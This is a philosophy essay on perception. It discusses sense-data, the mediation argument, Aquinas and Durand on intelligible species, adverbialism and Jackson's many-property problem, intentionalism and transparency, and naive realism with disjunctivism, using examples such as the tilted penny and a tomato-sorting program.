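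In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) considered an after-image that is yellowish at its edge and orange at its centre. A critic objects that it can't be a brain process, because a surgeon looking into the brain would see nothing of that colour. Smart replied that he was identifying the *experience of having* an after-image with a brain process, not the after-image itself, and that the experience is not yellowish-orange. In his view there is, in a sense, no such thing as the after-image. Trees and wallpaper can be green, but the experience of seeing or imagining them cannot be, except in a derived sense of the word.

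Smart then had to explain what someone is reporting when she says she has an orange after-image. He suggested she means roughly that something is going on in her that is like what goes on when she really sees an orange in good light. This leaves open what the something is. In the same way, a person who has never heard of doctors can truly say that someone is in the room when that person is the doctor. Smart also had to explain colour words without bringing coloured sensations back in, so he appealed to how people sort things. Roughly, a thing is red if a person with normal sight could not easily pick it out from a heap of geranium petals but could pick it out from a heap of lettuce leaves.

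Smart was unsure about the part of this that requires a person to notice that her experience is like an earlier one without being able to say in what respect. People seem to notice such likenesses between faces, but a critic can reply that they are at least looking at the features they cannot name. Smart said that the objection from the qualities of sensations was the strongest he faced and the one he was least confident of having answered.

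Place and Smart describe how a report of an orange after-image could be true although nothing orange exists. This leaves step 2 possible but does not prove it. Place complained that a green object inside the perceiver would not belong to the world of physics, but a sense-datum theorist who thinks the mind is not physical can accept that.

### A tomato stored as three numbers

Suppose a farm sorts its tomatoes with a camera and a small program. For each point in a picture, the camera stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for the amounts of red, green and blue light. A point on a ripe tomato gets (200, 30, 20). In binary these numbers are 11001000, 00011110 and 00010100, and the memory chip holds them as a pattern of electric charges. Nothing in the chip is red, and making part of it red would not help the program sort tomatoes.

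The program counts a point as red if the first number is above 150 and more than twice as large as each of the others. The point on the ripe tomato passes, while a point on an unripe tomato, with the numbers (90, 150, 60), fails. If most of the points pass, a mechanical arm pushes the tomato into the box for ripe fruit.

The stored numbers carry the information that the tomato is red, as step 1 requires. They also fit step 4, because the program has to read the numbers but has no record of where they are in memory or how the chip stores them. A programmer could add a line that reports the state of the memory, which would give the machine a second representation about the first, but the machine doesn't need one to sort tomatoes.

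Now suppose another program reads the same three numbers in reverse order, as blue, green and red. For this program 200 is the amount of blue and 20 is the amount of red, so the same charges stand for a strong blue. This is a common mistake. The image library OpenCV stores the blue number first by default, and programmers who forget this see red tomatoes displayed as blue. Nothing in the charges makes them stand for red. If an engineer also reverses the order in the camera, the tomatoes go into the right box again, because the part that writes the numbers and the part that uses them agree on the order.

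People designed the sorter, labelled the numbers and wanted ripe tomatoes, and the example doesn't explain what would give the numbers a meaning without those people. Hardly anyone would say that the tomato *looks* red to the sorter, either. The example shows that a machine can sort by colour using representations that have no colour themselves, but it doesn't show that a red appearance involves nothing more than such sorting.

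### Knowing a thing by means of something else

The distinction in the second half of the argument is medieval. In *The Mode and Order of Intellective Understanding*, part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas asked whether the "intelligible species", a form that the intellect abstracts from what the senses supply, is what we understand or that *by which* we understand. Some people held that we can know only what our powers of knowing receive in themselves. Aquinas rejected this and said that the species is that by which we understand.

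He gave two reasons. If we understood only the species in our own souls, every science would be about things in the soul, and every judgement would be true. Suppose a man with a healthy tongue judges honey sweet and a man with a diseased tongue judges it bitter. If each is judging only how his own tongue is affected, both are right. To explain how the second man can be wrong, we have to say that he is judging the honey.

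These are good arguments against the view that we know *nothing but* what we receive. They are less effective against most sense-datum theorists, who say that the man with the diseased tongue can make two judgements, one about a bitter sense-datum and one about the honey, and that only the second is mistaken. Their view also allows a science of honey to be about honey, even if chemists must begin from sense-data.

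Aquinas thought that the intellect can reflect on itself and so understand its own act and the species by which it understands. But in his view it understands the thing first, and the species only secondarily. Step 4 likewise allows that a person may later find out about her vehicles.

Aquinas also accepted part of the first half. A rock is material, but it exists immaterially in the mind of someone who understands it, and he did not think this difference made the understanding false. But he still required likeness. The soul contains the species of the rock, not the rock itself, and the species is a likeness of the rock, as the heat of a fire is a likeness of the heat in whatever it warms.

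In *Optics*, Descartes gave an example that doesn't need species. A blind man holds a stick in each hand and uses them to find things. As he turns a hand, its nerves cause a change in his brain, which lets him tell where the objects at the ends of the sticks are. Descartes said the man can do this without knowing or thinking of where his hands are. He learns about the objects by means of the position of his hands and the changes in his brain, but he need not attend to either.

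Descartes applied the same idea to sight. He believed that a picture of the object passes from the eye into the brain and still resembles the object to some extent. But he denied that this resemblance makes us see, "as if there were yet other eyes within our brain" to look at the picture. He added that the pictures in our eyes usually contain only ovals and rhombuses when they make us see circles and squares. If seeing a circle required an inner viewer who looked at an oval, we would have to explain how the inner viewer sees.

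Dennett makes a similar point in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) with Shakey, a robot that engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. Shakey could tell boxes from pyramids. A computer turned the picture from its television camera into an array of 0s and 1s, found the edges, and classified the corners where they met. A monitor displayed the pictures to human onlookers, who could see the outlines become clearer at each stage. The monitor was only for the onlookers, and if someone had unplugged the monitor, Shakey would still have been able to tell boxes from pyramids.

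Dennett extends the point to colour in the chapter *Qualia Disqualified*. According to the standard story, science has taken colour out of the physical world, so colour must be in the eye and brain of the beholder. Dennett asks what it could be doing there. He imagines a machine that compares two remembered shades of red by retrieving a number for each and subtracting one from the other. The machine needs no inner paint, which he calls "figment", and he claims that we don't need it either. The example doesn't establish this claim about people, because a sense-datum theorist can agree about the machine and say that people are different because things look red to them.

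### Durand's objection

Durand of Saint-Pourçain, a Dominican like Aquinas, argued in the early fourteenth century that the species theory does not work. *Durand of St.-Paurçain and Thomas Aquinas on Representation* reconstructs his objection, which is important because it uses the two halves of the mediation argument against each other.

A painting of a sheep can represent a sheep without being one. Durand would say this is because someone sees the painting and goes on from it to think of a sheep. Nobody can take this step from a representation they aren't aware of. Durand held that such a representation could lead the mind to an object only by being a perfect likeness of it, which means being the same kind of thing. So we have to know vehicles first if they differ in kind from their objects, which is the first half of the argument, and they must be of the same kind as their objects if we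 don't have to know them, which is the second half. Durand thought that this ruled species out, since a species in the mind is a quality and a cat is a substance.

John Capreolus, a fifteenth-century follower of Aquinas, accused Durand of equivocating. He argued that we see a thing *in* a mirror, so we must see the mirror first, but we see a thing *by means of* a species without seeing the species. Durand knew this distinction, however, and stated it in another work. He wanted to know what makes an unseen species of cats represent cats and not dogs. His teacher Hervaeus Natalis answered that a species has a "representational likeness" to its object and need not be like it in its being. Durand considered this sort of answer empty, because it amounts only to saying that one thing represents and the other is represented.

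Durand was right to demand an explanation, but he was wrong that an unseen representation has to be a perfect likeness. The numbers in the tomato sorter are not red, and nobody looks at them while it runs. They still guide the arm to the right fruit, because the camera produces them in a regular way and the rest of the machine uses them. Durand considered whether a species might represent its object because it is an effect of that object. He rightly objected that many effects represent nothing, but the sorter's numbers are effects that the machine also uses.

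Durand's objection does show that the standard examples don't all support the same thing. Engravings, words and Descartes's compass depend on people to look at and understand them. According to Ortín Nadal, late scholastic writers called such signs "instrumental" and distinguished them from "formal" signs, which produce knowledge without themselves being experienced. Instrumental signs are strong evidence for step 1, but not for step 4. If brain states were like them, someone inside the brain would have to read them, and that reader would need a brain too.

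The sorter and Shakey work without anyone reading their internal states. But people built them and decided what the states would stand for, so a critic can say that the states get their meaning only from those people. Nobody assigned a meaning to the brain states of the blind man or the person with an after-image, but these examples, unlike the first two, are disputed. A sense-datum theorist will not agree that someone with an orange after-image is only representing something orange. The defender of the mediation argument therefore needs an account of how a state can have content without anyone interpreting it.

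### Is the inference to sense-data a fallacy?

Chisholm's "sense-datum fallacy" is the step from "appears elliptical" to "there is an elliptical appearance". Steps of this form fail for many adjectives. If a man looks tired, for example, it doesn't follow that there is a look which is itself tired.

But sense-datum theorists need not defend the step for every adjective. The Phenomenal Principle covers only sensible qualities, and tiredness is not one of them; we judge that a man is tired from the colour of his face and the way he holds himself. A form of inference can fail in general and still be reliable in a limited range of cases. For example, we can infer that something is a duck if it is a white duck, but not if it is a toy duck. So the critic needs an example in which something appears to have a colour or shape and nothing the perceiver is aware of has it. The stick in water is such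 an example only if the sense-datum theory is false.

In *The Problem of Perception* (2002), A. D. Smith, himself a direct realist, sets out how sense-datum theorists argue for the step. They reason roughly as follows. When someone looks at a white wall in red light, red is present to her in a way that it isn't when she merely thinks about red in the dark. A quality can be present only as the quality of something. The wall isn't red, so something else must be red, and she is aware of that thing.

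A critic of this reasoning can deny the mediation argument's claim that red can be present to the perceiver only if something she is aware of is red. Perhaps the experience represents the wall as red, in a way that differs from merely thinking about red. Anyone who says this has to explain the difference and answer Broad's question about the penny. Place's term "phenomenological fallacy" fairly describes the mistake of moving from "she reports a green after-image" to "there is a green thing in her" without noticing the step. Smith's theorists are aware of the step and argue for it, so their critics have to answer that argument.

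### Causal and epistemic intermediaries

The contrast between causal and epistemic intermediaries comes from Donald Davidson's *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983). Davidson accepted that sensations come between the world and our beliefs and help to cause those beliefs, but he denied that they are our evidence. In his view, only another belief can be a reason for holding a belief, and a sensation is not a belief. He thought that if we treated sensations as sources of information about the world, we could never check whether that information was true.

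Someone can use the contrast without accepting that only beliefs can justify beliefs. Descartes mentions people who look through yellow glass and attribute its colour to everything they see. The glass comes between them and a white wall, affects how the wall looks, and even has the colour the wall appears to have. Yet they see the wall as yellow, and may not realise that the glass is there. Learning about the glass would give them a reason to doubt that the wall is yellow, but it doesn't follow that they had been inferring the wall's colour from the colour of the glass.

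The contrast works well against a short version of the causal argument for sense-data. What a person seems to see depends directly on her brain and only indirectly on the tomato. So, the argument goes, she is directly aware of something in her brain, or something her brain produces, and only indirectly aware of the tomato. Plenty of evidence supports the premise. Helmholtz pointed out that an electric current through the eye produces a sensation of light, and Descartes noted that people struck in the eye see sparks in a dark room. Descartes concluded that the soul "does not see directly, but only by means of the brain". But "directly" can mean that there are no intermediate causes, or that the perceiver doesn't have to be aware of anything else first. The evidence concerns only the first meaning. When someone talks to a friend on the telephone, the earpiece is the nearest cause of what she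 hears, but she can learn that he is coming to dinner without learning anything about the earpiece.

Robinson's version relies on hallucination, so the critic also needs the first half of the mediation argument to answer it. If someone hallucinates a tomato, calling the process in her brain a causal intermediary doesn't tell us what she is aware of, since there is no tomato for it to connect her to. The critic can say that she is in a state that represents a red tomato, and that she is not aware of anything red. The contrast between the two kinds of intermediary removes one bad reason for believing that she is aware of a red item, but the critic needs step 2 to explain how she could fail to be aware of one.

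The time-lag argument, which starts from a star that no longer exists when someone sees it, is weaker. The delay is only a fact about the causal chain, and a representation that exists now can be about something past, just as a photograph can outlast the house it shows. If the viewer believes that the star still exists, she is wrong about when it existed.

The argument is weaker still when extended to nearby objects. Light from a tomato a metre away arrives in about three billionths of a second, and the tomato is normally still there. So even if nobody can see what no longer exists, it doesn't follow that someone looking at the tomato fails to see it. At most, it follows that she sees it as it was very slightly earlier. Robinson needs to add that she could see only the tomato's momentary state, or that she must see the same kind of thing in this case as in the case of the dead star.

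The distant star is harder for naive realists to explain, because they think the external object is part of the experience in ordinary perception. They have to say how a star that no longer exists can be part of an experience someone has tonight, and they can't answer that the experience merely represents the star. The mediation argument therefore helps people who think perceiving is representing more than it helps direct realists who deny this.

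### How far the argument reaches

If the mediation argument succeeds, a red appearance alone doesn't show that there is a red inner item, and perception's dependence on an inner item doesn't by itself show that we know only that item. There could still be red inner items, because a vehicle can have the property it represents. The word "red" can be printed in red ink, and the glass in Descartes's example is yellow and makes the wall look yellow. Lee, who takes sense-data to be vehicles, can accept the whole second half of the argument.

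A critic needs another premise to show that there are no sense-data, and Smart's was simplicity. He thought no experiment could decide between his view and the view that brain processes produce experiences as something extra. He compared the second view with the theory of the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse, who believed that God created the Earth around 4000 BC with fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could refute Gosse, but his theory leaves millions of facts unexplained. Smart thought laws connecting brain processes with extra mental items would be just as hard to accept.

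Simplicity favours the theory with fewer kinds of things only if that theory explains as much as its rival. Gosse's opponents could explain the fossils. Broad introduced sensa to explain why a round penny looks elliptical, and the mediation argument provides no alternative explanation. According to the argument, an experience might represent an ellipse without containing one, but this leaves open what kind of representing would make the penny *look* elliptical to someone.

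## Accounts of appearance without coloured inner objects

Someone who rejects sense-data still has to explain what is happening when a tilted penny looks elliptical. Three theories try to do this, and all three reject the Phenomenal Principle. Adverbialists say the elliptical look is a way of sensing, intentionalists say it is part of what the experience represents, and naive realists explain it by the relation between the penny itself and the viewer.

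### Sensing redly

Adverbialists think "she senses red" means that she senses *redly*. On this view, the sentence describes how she senses, just as "she dances a waltz" describes how she dances. C. J. Ducasse in 1942 and Roderick Chisholm in 1957 treated it in much this way. The sentence seems instead to report a relation between her and a red item, as "she kicks a ball" reports a relation between her and a ball. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005), the adverbial theory needs only people, their experiences and the ways in which those experiences vary.

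The experience has some feature that corresponds to red, but the experience is not red, and she does not look at the feature. This makes the theory easier to combine with materialism. When someone looks at a tilted coin, nothing in their brain is silver and elliptical. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Perception*, it is not clear why a brain state could not be a state of being "appeared to silver-elliptical-ly".

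Adverbialists say that someone looking at a tilted penny senses elliptically. On Chisholm's account, she can still know that the penny is round, because how it appears to her is distinct from what she takes it to be. In *Perceiving*, he suggested that a person perceives something to be round if it is round, it appears to her in some way, she takes it to be round, and she has adequate evidence for taking it so. All four conditions can hold when the penny is tilted.

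An adverbialist can answer Broad's question about why the penny seems elliptical by saying that light from it makes her sense elliptically rather than squarely. If Broad asks why this way of sensing is called "elliptically", she can say that it is how people normally sense when they look at an elliptical thing straight on. This answer identifies the way of sensing by its usual cause, as Place and Smart did with after-images, but it does not explain why sensing this way makes it seem to her that an ellipse is there.

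Panayot Butchvarov pressed a related objection in 1980. Experience seems to be *of* things, and the adverbialist can explain this only by appealing to ways of sensing. Adding that a tomato causes the perceiver to sense redly does not help, because carbon monoxide in a room may cause someone to have a headache without making her conscious of carbon monoxide. An adverbialist could answer Butchvarov by borrowing the main idea of intentionalism and saying that sensing redly is itself a way of representing something as red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the contents of perception notes that the core of adverbialism allows this, although its early defenders thought that experiences are neither accurate nor inaccurate and that mistakes lie only in the beliefs they cause.

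### Jackson's many-property problem

The best-known objection to adverbialism is Frank Jackson's, from 1975. Suppose Mary sees a red square beside a green circle. The adverbialist says that she senses redly and squarely and greenly and circularly. If she instead sees a green square beside a red circle, the adverbialist says that she senses greenly and squarely and redly and circularly. Both descriptions contain the same four adverbs, and reordering adverbs joined by "and" does not change whether a description is true. So the theory gives the same description of two obviously different experiences.

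The natural repair is to join the adverbs that belong together, so that Mary senses red-squarely and green-circularly in the first case, and green-squarely and red-circularly in the second. But the repaired theory has trouble explaining why anyone who experiences a red square also experiences red. If "red-squarely" is a single unit, the "red" in it has no meaning of its own, just as the "red" in "hundred" has none.

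Crane and Grzankowski, in *The Significance of the Many Property Problem*, think that the adverbialist's best response may be to accept it as a basic, unexplained fact that sensing red-squarely involves sensing redly. They admit that it is hard not to find this ad hoc. *The Many Property Problem*, a chapter of Wylie Breckenridge's 2018 book on visual experience, offers an explanation. An experience that occurs in one way also occurs in many more general ways, just as a scarlet thing is also red. Sensing red-squarely would then be a specific way of sensing redly.

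This is better than a bare stipulation, because nobody finds it mysterious that scarlet things are red. But the comparison isn't exact, because a red square seems to combine a colour with a shape that other colours can have, whereas scarlet is not red with something added. Mary can also sense red-squarely and red-circularly at once if she sees two red shapes, whereas nothing can be scarlet and crimson all over. The adverbialist still has to explain how the specific ways of sensing are built up from the general ones.

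Another reply treats adverbialism as a theory of events and their properties, as Justin D'Ambrosio's *A New Perceptual Adverbialism* (2019) does. An adverbialist could then say that two events of sensing occur in Mary, one redly and squarely, the other greenly and circularly. This distinguishes the two scenes, and it follows that one of the events occurs redly. But the square also looks to be *beside* the circle. If the events lie side by side in a kind of inner space, they begin to resemble sense-data. If they don't, the adverbialist needs a further account of "beside". Gow (2023), in *Beyond adverbialism*, argues that the debate has focused too much on the odd vocabulary and that Jackson's problem also applies to the states the vocabulary describes. Whatever words the adverbialist uses, something about Mary's state has to connect the red with the square.

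An intentionalist seems to have no such difficulty. In the first case Mary's experience represents that something is red and square and something else is green and circular:

∃*x*(Red *x* ∧ Square *x*) ∧ ∃*y*(Green *y* ∧ Circular *y*)

In the second case the colours are swapped. The variables *x* and *y* link each colour to its shape. "Something is red and square" also entails "something is red".

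Crane and Grzankowski reply that this last step needs more argument. "Something is red" also entails "something is red and 2 + 2 = 4", but nobody has a visual experience with that content. So an experience doesn't represent everything that its content entails, and the intentionalist has to explain why Mary's experience of a red square must represent red when it need not represent arithmetic. Naive realists have a similar problem, because a red square has microscopic properties that Mary cannot see. Crane and Grzankowski conclude that every leading theory takes for granted some facts about which properties appear together.

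They are right about the inference from "red square" to "red", but Jackson's problem also requires them to tell the two scenes apart. Intentionalists and naive realists can do this easily, because both appeal to things that are red and square, or that the experience represents as red and square. Adverbialists gave up those things to avoid sense-data, so only they need a substitute.

### Experience as representation

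A story can be about a blue dog even if no page of the book is blue and no such dog exists. Intentionalists think experience can present a red tomato or an elliptical outline in a similar way.

G. E. M. Anscombe reached the idea through grammar, in a 1965 essay (reprinted in Anscombe 1981, *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*). A man aims at what he takes for a stag, but it is his father. In one sense he is aiming at his father and in another he is not. Anscombe called the stag the *intentional object* of his aiming, because "a stag" is the description under which he aims. His father is the *material object*, the actual thing in his sights. An intentional object need not exist. The Greeks worshipped Zeus, for example, though there is no Zeus. An intentional object can also be indefinite, since someone can think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, although any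 man he hits must have a particular height.

Anscombe found the same features in seeing. A person looking through a window may see a lot of snowflakes but no definite number of them. In a test for squint, the patient moves two handles until she sees a bird in a nest, although the bird and the nest are on separate cards. The speckled hen is not a problem on this view, because an experience can convey only "many speckles" without there being anything that has an indefinite number of speckles.

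On this account, when someone looks at a tilted penny, "what she sees is elliptical" can be true because it gives the intentional object of her seeing. Sense-datum theorists go wrong by taking the words to name a thing. In "John sent Mary a book", the direct object is a book, but it would be silly to conclude that John sent Mary a direct object. Anscombe thought it just as mistaken to move from "the visual impression is what you see" to "you see an impression". She also criticised opponents of sense-data who insisted that people can see only what is really there. She thought sense-datum theorists were right that anyone who sees must see *something*, in the sense that her experience has a content she could at least begin to describe.

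Her grammatical point removes the need for an elliptical thing, but it doesn't explain how an experience comes to have content. Later intentionalists tried to build a theory of experience around the idea. In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske holds that what it is like to have an experience depends entirely on the properties the experience represents things as having. An experience also has the property of representing something as moving, but Dretske suspects that this property doesn't look like anything, just as a word's property of meaning *dog* doesn't look like a dog.

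Dretske treats hallucination in the same way. A faulty radar can show an aircraft approaching from the east when the sky is empty. Someone who hallucinates a pink rat is in a state that represents something pink and rat-shaped, and she is aware of those properties although nothing there has them. That explains why she seems to see a pink rat and not a brown table. The account does not require anything to be pink, though some people will find awareness of a pinkness that belongs to nothing as strange as awareness of a pink sense-datum.

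Representing in this sense is not believing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions look unequal even to someone who has measured them and is sure they are equal. This counts against the suggestion, made by David Armstrong and George Pitcher around 1970, that perceiving is acquiring beliefs. Dretske adds that experience does not need concepts, since five fingers look different from four to a child who cannot count.

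Dretske's treatment of an example from Christopher Peacocke suggests that an experience of the tilted penny represents both the penny's round shape and the elliptical area it takes up in the view. In the example, two trees of the same size stand 100 and 200 yards away. They look the same size, yet in some sense the nearer one looks bigger. If each is 10 metres tall, the nearer tree takes up about 6 degrees of the viewer's field of view and the other about 3. Dretske says that the experience represents the trees as equal in size and also as taking up different amounts of the view from where the viewer stands. If an experience of the penny represented it simply as elliptical, every sideways look at a coin would be an illusion, and this would leave out the fact that the penny also looks round.

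The penny has a shape of its own and also an outline from a given place. From a distance, a disc turned 60 degrees away from facing the viewer has the outline of an ellipse half as high as it is wide. So the experience can correctly represent the penny both as round and slanted and as having this outline from here. The intentionalist can then tell Broad that the penny seems elliptical, and not square, because its outline from here is elliptical and the experience represents that outline. The bent stick needs a different treatment, because the stick is straight and the experience wrongly represents it as bent.

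Peacocke drew the opposite conclusion from the trees. He took them to show that visual experiences have phenomenal properties beyond what they represent (Millar 2010, *Peacocke's trees*). Dretske's reply blocks this conclusion if people see how much of the view a thing takes up. People clearly make some use of such facts, for instance when they move sideways so that a pillar no longer hides the stage. It is less obvious that the felt difference between the trees consists entirely in representing these facts.

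Intentionalists usually consider themselves direct realists. They say that a person sees the penny itself when her experience represents it and the penny causes that experience in the right way.

### The argument from transparency

Gilbert Harman (1990) asked his readers to look at a tree and try to attend to features of their own experience. He predicted that they would find only features of the tree, including how it is related to them "from here". Someone looking at a painting of a unicorn can study the paint as well as the unicorn. But when she looks at a real tree, Harman said, she is not aware of any "mental paint" that makes her experience an experience of a tree.

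Intentionalists turn this observation, the transparency of experience, into an argument:

1. When someone attends to what it is like to see a tomato, the qualities she finds are qualities that the tomato and its surroundings seem to have.
2. In a hallucination that feels the same, she finds the same qualities, but no tomato is there to have them.
3. The best explanation is that both experiences represent these qualities, not that either experience has them.

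The argument is a problem for adverbialists, who hold that seeing red differs from seeing green in the way the experience itself occurs. Harman says that nobody can find such a difference by looking for it. The argument is less of a problem for sense-datum theorists, who can agree that the red seems to be on the tomato but say that the viewer is attending to a red sense-datum and taking it for the tomato's surface. Introspection alone cannot show that they are wrong. Naive realists can also accept the argument's first step, since in their view the viewer finds the tomato's redness because the tomato is part of her experience.

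Critics of transparency have looked for features of experience that do not seem to be features of things, and their favourite example is blurred vision. When a short-sighted man takes off his glasses, the churchyard looks different, but the gravestones don't seem to him to have changed. Kent Bach argued that the blurriness must therefore belong to the experience, and Smith (2007), in *Translucent experiences*, calls blurred vision an "insuperable objection" to transparency.

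Dretske answers that nothing in the man's head becomes blurry, any more than rose-coloured glasses turn his visual cortex pink. He compares an out-of-focus photograph of a block of ice with a sharp photograph of a wispy cloud. The two pictures may look alike, but the first is blurry only because it shows a sharp-edged thing as having fuzzy edges. Dretske thinks blurred vision similarly represents gravestones as fuzzy when they are not.

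This implies that seeing a sharp thing blurrily could be just like seeing a fuzzy thing clearly. The two do sometimes seem alike, as in Anscombe's example of a person who sees blurred print and asks whether it is the print or her eyes. But the man who takes off his glasses normally has no doubt, and he may not be relying only on his memory of taking them off. An intentionalist can do better by saying that blurred vision represents less, not that it represents wrongly. Clear sight of a cloud represents its edge as gradual, while blurred sight of a gravestone represents an edge somewhere within a band without specifying where. Michael Tye has defended a reply of this kind. It gives the two experiences different contents and fits the fact that people with blurred vision lose information.

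Smith may still be right that people notice the blur as a fault in their seeing, and if so, Harman's claim is too strong. But it would not follow that sense-data exist. A blurred experience need not have fuzzy edges, and a feature of the experience could be the kind adverbialists believe in.

Ned Block raised a different case, in which hearing something overhead feels unlike seeing it there, though both experiences represent the same location. Tye answers that the auditory experience also represents loudness. Dretske adds that experiences may represent which sense the information comes through. This lets him explain any felt difference by finding something further for the experience to represent. He presents this as a strength, but it also makes his thesis very hard to test. The thesis needs independent evidence about what experiences represent, and an answer to the objection that a state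 could represent red without anything looking red to anyone.

### The tomato as part of the experience

Contrary to the other two theories, naive realists and sense-datum theorists both think that when a person sees a red tomato, her experience is a relation to something that really is red, and that its redness explains what her experience is like. But naive realists think the red thing is the tomato itself rather than a sense-datum. On their view, her experience could not occur without the tomato, just as a handshake could not occur with only one person.

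Philosophers who defend these accounts reject sense-data because a sense-datum would replace the tomato as the thing we are directly aware of when we see a tomato. In *Intentionalism and the Argument from No Common Content*, Tye (2007) contrasts seeing a deer's footprint in the snow with seeing a table. Someone who sees the footprint is in touch with the deer only indirectly, whereas someone who sees a table sees its facing surface, with no table-like impression in between.

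Replacing the sense-datum with a representation does not satisfy naive realists either. A representation of a tomato can exist when no tomato does, and on the intentionalist's account, a person has the same basic kind of experience whether they see a tomato or hallucinate one. When they do see one, the tomato contributes only as a cause of the experience. Naive realists think this misses what seeing adds to thinking. A woman can think of a churchyard in spring while snow lies on it, but when she looks at it, how it is now shapes her experience. Naive realists can also answer Broad's question about where people get the idea of red by saying that they get it from seeing red things. An intentionalist will reply that experience can depend on the churchyard from moment to moment and still be a representation, as a live television picture does. The two sides disagree about whether such dependence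 is enough to make the churchyard itself present to her.

Bill Brewer's account of illusion offers naive realists a way to explain how the penny looks. According to Brewer, a thing can look F without being F if, from the viewer's position and in the prevailing conditions, it has "visually relevant similarities" to standard examples of F things. These are roughly similarities in the light that reaches the eye and in how the visual system processes it. In Brewer's example, a white piece of chalk looks red in abnormal light. On this account, the viewer is aware only of the penny, which looks elliptical at a slant because it sends the eye light with the same outline as an ellipse seen face-on. It also looks round because it resembles other slanted discs, for example in its shading.

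Anscombe tells a story that supports the idea of such looks. At a meeting in Oxford, Frank Cioffi brought in a stick in a glass vessel of water and asked an over-confident philosopher whether they meant to say that it did not look bent. The philosopher said that it looked like a straight stick in water. Cioffi took it out, and it was bent. A straight stick in water and a bent one can share a look, and that look doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the stick.

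Broad had complained that nobody had worked out the Multiple Relation Theory, his alternative to sensa. Brewer's theory supplies some of the missing detail. It also allows the penny to have a look from every place in the room, as Russell wanted, without any unseen sensibilia. Its weak point is picking out the relevant similarities, since everything resembles everything else in some respect. It does this partly by appealing to how the visual system processes light. An intentionalist will suspect that this processing matters because it produces a representation of an ellipse.

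When someone hallucinates a tomato, there is no tomato to be part of the experience. Naive realists therefore usually hold that hallucinating is a different kind of state from seeing, even if the person cannot tell them apart. This view is called disjunctivism, and J. M. Hinton proposed it in 1973. The name comes from the claim that someone who seems to see a tomato is *either* seeing one *or* merely hallucinating, with no single basic kind of experience common to both.

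Critics object that Sam's hallucination of a table involves the same brain state as Sally's sight of one, and that the same immediate cause should have the same kind of effect. M. G. F. Martin answers that when someone sees a table, the table is part of the experience as well as a cause of it. Similarly, one person's arm movements can be the same in two cases but make a handshake in only one, depending on whether someone else is there.

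Martin saw that the critic can reverse the argument. A hallucination needs only the right brain state. That brain state also occurs when the person really sees a tomato, so the same kind of experience must occur then too. But if that kind of experience is enough to explain why the hallucinator seems to see something red and round, it should also be enough to explain why the person who sees the tomato does, without any appeal to the tomato.

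Martin replies by saying very little about hallucination. He holds that a perfect hallucination of a tomato, as an experience, is nothing more than a state the person cannot tell by introspection from seeing one. Seeing a tomato trivially has this property too, but the property cannot make seeing redundant, because it is defined in terms of seeing. This keeps the theory consistent, but it is less satisfying as an account of Sam's experience. Martin says Sam seems to see a brown table and not a pink rat because he cannot tell his state from seeing a brown table. Most people would expect the reverse, that he cannot tell the states apart because of how things seem to him. Intentionalists can say this, which is their main advantage over naive realists here. Naive realists can reply that intentionalists gain this advantage by making the tomato a mere cause of the experience even when someone actually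 sees it.

All these theories accept light and nerve signals as causal intermediaries. They differ over what else, if anything, comes between the perceiver and the tomato, and over what has the colour or shape that appears.

| View | Intermediaries beyond light and nerve signals | What has the quality that appears | The tilted penny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-datum theory | A sense-datum, of which the perceiver is directly aware | The sense-datum | She is aware of an elliptical sense-datum |
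| Adverbialism | No object of awareness, only a way of sensing | Perhaps nothing; the experience occurs redly but is not red | She senses elliptically |
| Intentionalism | A representing state, of which she need not be aware | The tomato, if the experience is accurate; the state need not have it | Her experience represents a round, slanted thing with an elliptical outline from here |
| Naive realism | None in good cases; the tomato is part of the experience | The tomato, in good cases | From here, the penny itself is visually similar to an ellipse |

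## Whether representing a colour is enough to explain seeing it

Someone who believes that there is a red tomato in the fridge represents a tomato as red, but nothing looks red to her. If she opens the fridge and sees the tomato, it looks red to her, and intentionalists have to explain this change. A sense-datum theorist can accept the points about maps, thermometers and engravings and still think that they don't explain it.

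### What representation seems to leave out

In *Sensible Qualities and Their Instances*, Umrao Sethi uses the name Perceptual Presence for the claim that every sensory experience makes a person aware of an *instance* of a sensible quality, such as the redness of one particular thing. Sethi thinks that Broad and Price accepted this claim because it captures the difference between experience and belief. Someone who wrongly believes that a door is red is not confronted with red as they would be if they hallucinated a red door. Philosophers introduced the notion of representation to explain how states like beliefs can be true or false, and Sethi sees no reason why it should also explain the vividness of experience.

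Sethi rejects two attempts to explain colour experience by adding something to representation. Some intentionalists say that a person who hallucinates a red door is aware of redness itself, a universal, even though nothing in front of them is red. Sethi objects that a universal is abstract, whereas what seems to be present is a red thing, here and now. Other philosophers say that the experience has a quality of its own, which is not redness. Sethi replies that this does not explain why it is *redness* that seems present.

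Sethi assumes Perceptual Presence to see what follows from it, and does not fully defend it. The assumption doesn't lead her to the classical theory. She thinks a person who sees a red cardinal can be aware of the bird's own redness, which would exist even if nobody were looking, and that only a person who hallucinates a cardinal is aware of a redness that depends on her mind. So even if Sethi is right about presence, seeing a tomato need not involve a sense-datum.

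In *Why Phenomenal Content is not Intentional*, Howard Robinson also argues against the intentionalist claim that intentionality "goes all the way down", covering the pinkness and shape of a hallucinated pink elephant as well as its being an elephant. He points out that nobody seems able to analyse having a sensation into simpler mental terms. If sensations are a kind of representing, this kind of representing must be basic and unanalysable too. An intentionalist may accept that, but the theory then explains less than it first appeared to.

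In *Perception and illusion*, Adam Pautz (2024) defends intentionalism against Sethi with a real case. Buddy Burmester has Charles Bonnet syndrome, a condition in which people with poor sight have vivid hallucinations. He once hallucinated a purple flower with an irregular outline, and later drew it. The hallucination let him know what it would be like for something to have that colour and shape. Sethi holds that it could do this only if the colour and shape were actually present to him. Pautz thinks it was enough that they *seemed* present. He admits that this is somewhat counterintuitive but thinks the alternative is worse. If the shape was actually present, a non-physical thing must have had it, because no physical thing nearby did. That brings back the old problems about where sense-data are and how definite they are.

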